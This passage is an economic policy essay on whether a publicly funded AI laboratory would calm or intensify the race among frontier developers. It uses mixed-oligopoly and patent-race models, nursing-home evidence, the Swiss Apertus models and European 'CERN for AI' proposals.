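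A public laboratory's safer approach matters only if it has a real chance of winning. An extra competitor often makes the others hurry, but a public laboratory can have a different effect. In the earlier example, two firms compete for a prize of 100 and split their budgets between speed and safety. Suppose a public laboratory joins them with four times a firm's budget and spends only 5% of it on speed, so its risk of causing a disaster is 5%. Its effect on the firms depends on what they receive if the laboratory wins.

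| What each firm receives if the public laboratory wins | Each firm's spending on speed | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No public laboratory | 33% | 56% |
| 0 | 38% | 63% |
| 30 | 32% | 55% |
| 50 | 27% | 49% |

If the laboratory keeps everything it wins, its arrival makes the race more dangerous. Each firm is less likely to get the prize, so it has less to lose in a disaster and spends more on speed. If the laboratory would license its technology to both firms on generous terms, they lose little when it wins and can be more careful. In this example, the laboratory makes the race safer only if each firm expects to get at least 30 or so from the license.

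The firms must also believe the promise when they choose their speed. Unlike a start-up, a government can put such a promise into law or a treaty, but a later government may repeal it.

Replacing a competitor is again safer than joining the race. If the public laboratory replaced one of the two firms, the remaining firm would spend 29% of its budget on speed and the risk would fall to 33%, even if the laboratory shared nothing. In the Harris School's account, Wioletta Dziuda makes the related suggestion of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capabilities. A government with billions to spend might therefore do more good by buying an existing developer than by founding another.

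### A public firm among private ones

Economists have studied public competitors since the 1960s. They call a market a mixed oligopoly if it has only a few firms and at least one, usually state-owned, pursues something other than profit. Private firms in such markets hold back production to keep prices high. A public firm can counteract this by producing more.

It can also overdo it. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, compared a public firm that maximises social welfare with one that behaves like any other profit-seeking company. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, sets out their model. One public firm and n private firms sell the same good, and the price falls as total output, Q, rises:

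p = a − Q

where a is the size of the market. A firm that makes q units has costs of

f + kq²/2

where f is a fixed cost and k measures how quickly each extra unit becomes more expensive to make. Welfare is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they cost to produce. All the firms choose their output at the same time.

The next table shows welfare in this model when a = 100 and k = 1. It leaves out fixed costs, which are the same in both columns.

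| Private rivals | Public firm pursues welfare | Public firm pursues profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 3,611 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,878 | 3,889 |
| 5 | 4,198 | 4,219 |

With three or more private rivals, the public firm serves society better by maximizing profit than by trying to maximize welfare. De Fraja and Delbono called this "rather paradoxical" in their earlier working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986). The reason is the cost of production. With three rivals, the welfare-maximizing firm makes 28.6 units, the last of which costs 28.6. Its low price leaves each private firm making only 14.3 units, the last of which costs 14.3. Buyers pay less, but rivals could make the public firm's last units for about half as much.

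The loss is small, about 0.3% of welfare in this case. It disappears if the public firm can commit to its output before the others choose theirs. The firm would then make 21.9 units, and welfare would be 3,906, higher than under either policy in the table. The government could get the same result without having the firm choose first by telling its managers to give 57% of the weight to welfare and 43% to the firm's own profit, as long as rivals knew about the instruction.

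Yi and Wei (2024) find a similar result in *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* for competitors that can think only a few steps ahead. In their model, a public planner competes with one profit-seeking firm. Welfare is highest when the planner reasons exactly one step further than the firm, so a planner that credits its rival with too much foresight can do worse than one that reasons fewer steps ahead. The planner can also sometimes raise welfare by pursuing a goal other than welfare alone, such as one that gives some weight to its rival's profit.

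The figure of three rivals does not apply to AI, because extra output is good in an ordinary market but extra speed in an AI race is dangerous. A government founding an AI laboratory still faces the same difficulty in choosing its managers' goal. If the managers are told only to keep their own systems safe, they might spend nothing on speed, and the laboratory would then have no influence on anyone else's choices. If they are told to win, they might behave just like the companies they were supposed to restrain.

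A public firm may also change less than it seems to, because private firms can decide whether to enter the market. *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (2012) studies a public firm that produces as much as it can without making a loss. If private firms can enter freely, total output, total costs and welfare are the same with the public firm as without it. Replacing the whole market with a public monopoly, however, would raise welfare.

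A similar adjustment could make the AI race safer. If a public laboratory discouraged investors from funding a new private one, the number of competitors would not grow, and the careful laboratory would in effect have replaced a less careful one. But the model describes markets that any firm can afford to enter, and few can afford to enter the race for frontier AI.

### Public competitors in a race to invent

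A patent race resembles an AI race more closely than an ordinary market does, because the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. Private firms in a patent race tend to spend too much on research, since each hopes to take the reward from the others. Poyago-Theotoky's survey describes a 1993 model by Flavio Delbono and Vincenzo Denicolò in which a public firm joins such a race. Every firm spends less on research than it would if all were private, and welfare rises. A likely reason is that a public firm gains nothing by beating a rival to an invention that the rival would have made anyway.

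This is probably the best support the older literature offers for a public AI laboratory, but it depends on patents strong enough to prevent imitation. When rivals can easily copy an invention, private firms spend too little on research because each would rather wait for someone else to pay. In Poyago-Theotoky's model of this situation, the public firm is useful for the opposite reason, because it is willing to do the research that others avoid.

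AI has features of both situations. Developers spend enormous sums to be first, yet rivals often match a new model within months. A public laboratory might ease the race to be first, or it might do expensive research that other developers then copy. An economist who wants more innovation would welcome either outcome, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast would welcome only the first.

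Other models give less encouraging results. In one that Poyago-Theotoky describes, the public firm tries to produce as much as possible, and its private rival responds by investing more in research to lower its own costs. In another, a public research institute spends more than is best for society and aims for too small an advance. Small changes in the public body's goal can therefore reverse its effect on private research.

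A government may also want something other than safety or the world's welfare. Giacomo Corneo and Olivier Jeanne modelled an international market in which public firms serve only their own country's interests, and found that countries with a public firm become net exporters. By the same logic, a national AI laboratory might exist mainly to strengthen its country's industry or armed forces. Rival governments would then see it as a reason to speed up, even if its engineers worked carefully.

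### What nonprofit nursing homes did to their rivals

The theory can go either way, so it helps to look at real cases of mission-driven organisations competing with commercial ones. American nursing homes are among the best-studied cases. Companies run most of them for profit, but nonprofits and local governments run many others in the same towns.

Nonprofit nursing homes seem to give somewhat better care than for-profit ones. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing the two. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofits, and in three, every one favoured the for-profit homes. Combining the results, they found that nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and that their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores.

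That comparison does not show whether nonprofits improve their rivals. David Grabowski and Richard Hirth examined this in a 2003 study of for-profit nursing homes in areas with different shares of nonprofit care. A simple comparison could mislead, because demanding families might attract nonprofits to an area and also push its for-profit homes to provide better care. Grabowski and Hirth therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that help predict the nonprofit share but should not affect quality in any other way. They found that a larger nonprofit share improved care in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole. The finding depends on the assumption that these factors affect quality only through the nonprofit share, which nobody can fully test.

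Their explanation is that families who cannot judge quality take nonprofit status as a sign that a home is trustworthy. For example, a for-profit home might have 100 residents, only 40 of whose families can recognise poor care. Good care would cost an extra $10 a day for each resident, or $1,000 in total. Poor care would drive away the 40 informed families, and the home would lose $20 a day in profit from each, or $800 in total, so it provides poor care. If a nonprofit then opens nearby and attracts 30 of the families who cannot judge, good care for the remaining 70 residents costs only $700. That is less than the $800 the home would lose by providing poor care, so it switches to good care.

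A public AI developer might have the same effect on faults that some customers notice. If cautious hospitals and schools that cannot evaluate a model chose the public one, private developers would depend more on expert buyers. Like other pressure from customers, this would do little to reduce catastrophic risks. Nursing homes, unlike AI developers, also do not race. No home expects to win the national market by opening first, and one that takes an extra month to train its staff loses little.

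For-profit rivals can also influence a public developer. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols found in 2009 that nonprofit hospitals in American markets with many for-profit competitors were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. A public AI laboratory that depended on revenue might imitate its rivals in the same way. Stable public funding would relieve some of that pressure, but it wouldn't protect the laboratory from politicians who want quick results.

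### Apertus and the laboratories that Europe might build

The Harris School's article overstates the similarity when it ends its discussion of public AI by saying that Switzerland "is now advancing a similar model". In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a family of language models called Apertus, along with the training data and methods. They wanted the models to be transparent, comply with Swiss and European law, and support many languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They were not trying to reach AGI before careless rivals.

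Apertus was also far from the frontier. The larger of its first two models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for this model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The Swiss model therefore used roughly 30% as much computing as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

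Europe has for years discussed building a larger public laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimates that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is around €11 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026.

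Governments have so far promised money mostly for things other than a public AI developer. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. But a gigafactory provides computing power to others, and the companies that rent it will decide how careful to be. In November 2025 the Commission also launched RAISE, a programme to give scientists better access to AI, with €107 million for its pilot phase, which is about what Anthropic took in as revenue each day in the second quarter of 2026.

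In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would avoid joining the race because it would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Most of the benefit would come from the ban on everyone else, and the consortium's job would be to make that common rule acceptable by keeping research going under joint control. Without the ban, the consortium would be one more competitor, and probably a well-funded one.

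### Can a project far behind affect the race?

Gan's contest model can be used to estimate how much a distant competitor matters. Each month a laboratory falls behind divides its odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. Suppose two leading laboratories are level, a public laboratory trails them, and the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. The last column below, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how much a leader's expected payoff rises if it arrives one month earlier, before counting the added danger.

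| Public laboratory's position | Its chance of winning | A leader's gain from one month |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the race | – | 2.25% |
| Three years behind | 3% | 2.29% |
| Two years behind | 8% | 2.34% |
| One year behind | 17% | 2.43% |
| Level | 33% | 2.50% |

A laboratory that is three years behind barely changes what the leaders stand to gain, so it gives them almost no reason to hurry or relax. It also has little chance of winning in place of a more dangerous developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a distant follower also adds no danger of its own.

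A government may still have good reasons to pay for such a laboratory. Its staff would learn how developers train large models, which would help them regulate companies and judge what those companies tell them. They could test safety methods on models whose data and training they know in full, which outside researchers can seldom do with commercial systems. Like LawZero, a public project could also speed up safety research for everyone without leading or even entering the race.

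Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, as Anthropic argues. A public laboratory could study these dangers by getting access to private developers' models, which costs far less than building its own. But a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time, so the government would need either a law requiring access or its own frontier model to be sure it could keep studying them.

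### Publishing everything

Many public projects, including Apertus, publish what they make. Taxpayers paid for the work, and publication lets outsiders check it. Gan finds that laboratories slow to the pace of a common rule if they all publish their capability findings at once, so publication might also seem to calm the race.

Publication ends the contest because no laboratory can get ahead, but ending the contest would not by itself lower the risk of catastrophe to the common rule's 6%. If three laboratories kept their findings private but a lottery awarded the prize, each would still count only a third of the danger that its speed added for the industry. They would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability, and the risk would be 12%. If they all publish, they share a single frontier, so a laboratory that speeds up brings forward everyone's arrival date and adds to the danger in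 the same proportion. It therefore weighs all of the danger against all of the benefit, and the risk falls to 6%.

Even a short delay in publication would restore part of the reason to race. If one of three equally advanced laboratories could use each finding for three months before publishing it, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to about 38%. Gan stresses that the result assumes every laboratory publishes everything immediately, and that it does not show how to enforce this.

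If a public laboratory publishes its findings but its rivals keep theirs private, the developers do not have a shared frontier. In Gan's contest, the chance of winning depends only on the differences between arrival dates. If the public findings help every private developer equally, nobody's chance of winning changes, but everyone arrives sooner and has less time for safety research.

More often, publication helps developers unequally. A laboratory two years behind the frontier can teach OpenAI or Anthropic little about building capable models, but it can save a weaker company much trial and error. Suppose one developer leads another by 12 months and has a 71% chance of winning. If published research cuts the lead to four months, that chance falls to 57%. By Gan's formulas, with the same prize as before, the leader's gain from arriving a month earlier rises from 1.5% to 2.0%, while the follower's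 hardly changes, so the leader has more reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts more danger when a lead narrows.

Foreign developers can read what a publicly funded laboratory publishes, so a government that funded one to slow its own country's companies could speed up another country's. The laboratory could publish safety methods and keep capability research private, but many findings are useful for both, and researchers who expect to publish freely may not want to work there.

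Free models can also change what private developers are competing for. If a free public model shrank the prize, laboratories in Gan's model would race less hard, as they would under a cap on profits. But each laboratory also has ordinary business that it keeps whether or not it wins. If the public model cut that business to a third and left the prize unchanged, laboratories would have less to lose. They would raise their spending on capability to the 95% maximum, and the risk would rise from 75% to 81%.

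A free model that trails the frontier by a year or two competes mainly with everyday products such as translation, summaries and simple chatbots. If it became popular, it would be more likely to reduce companies' earnings from those products than to shrink the prize for winning the race. To shrink the prize, a public laboratory would have to be close enough to the frontier that companies expected it to give away the most advanced systems soon after anyone built them. That would require spending on the scale of the leading companies, and if those systems turned out to be very dangerous, everyone would have access to them.
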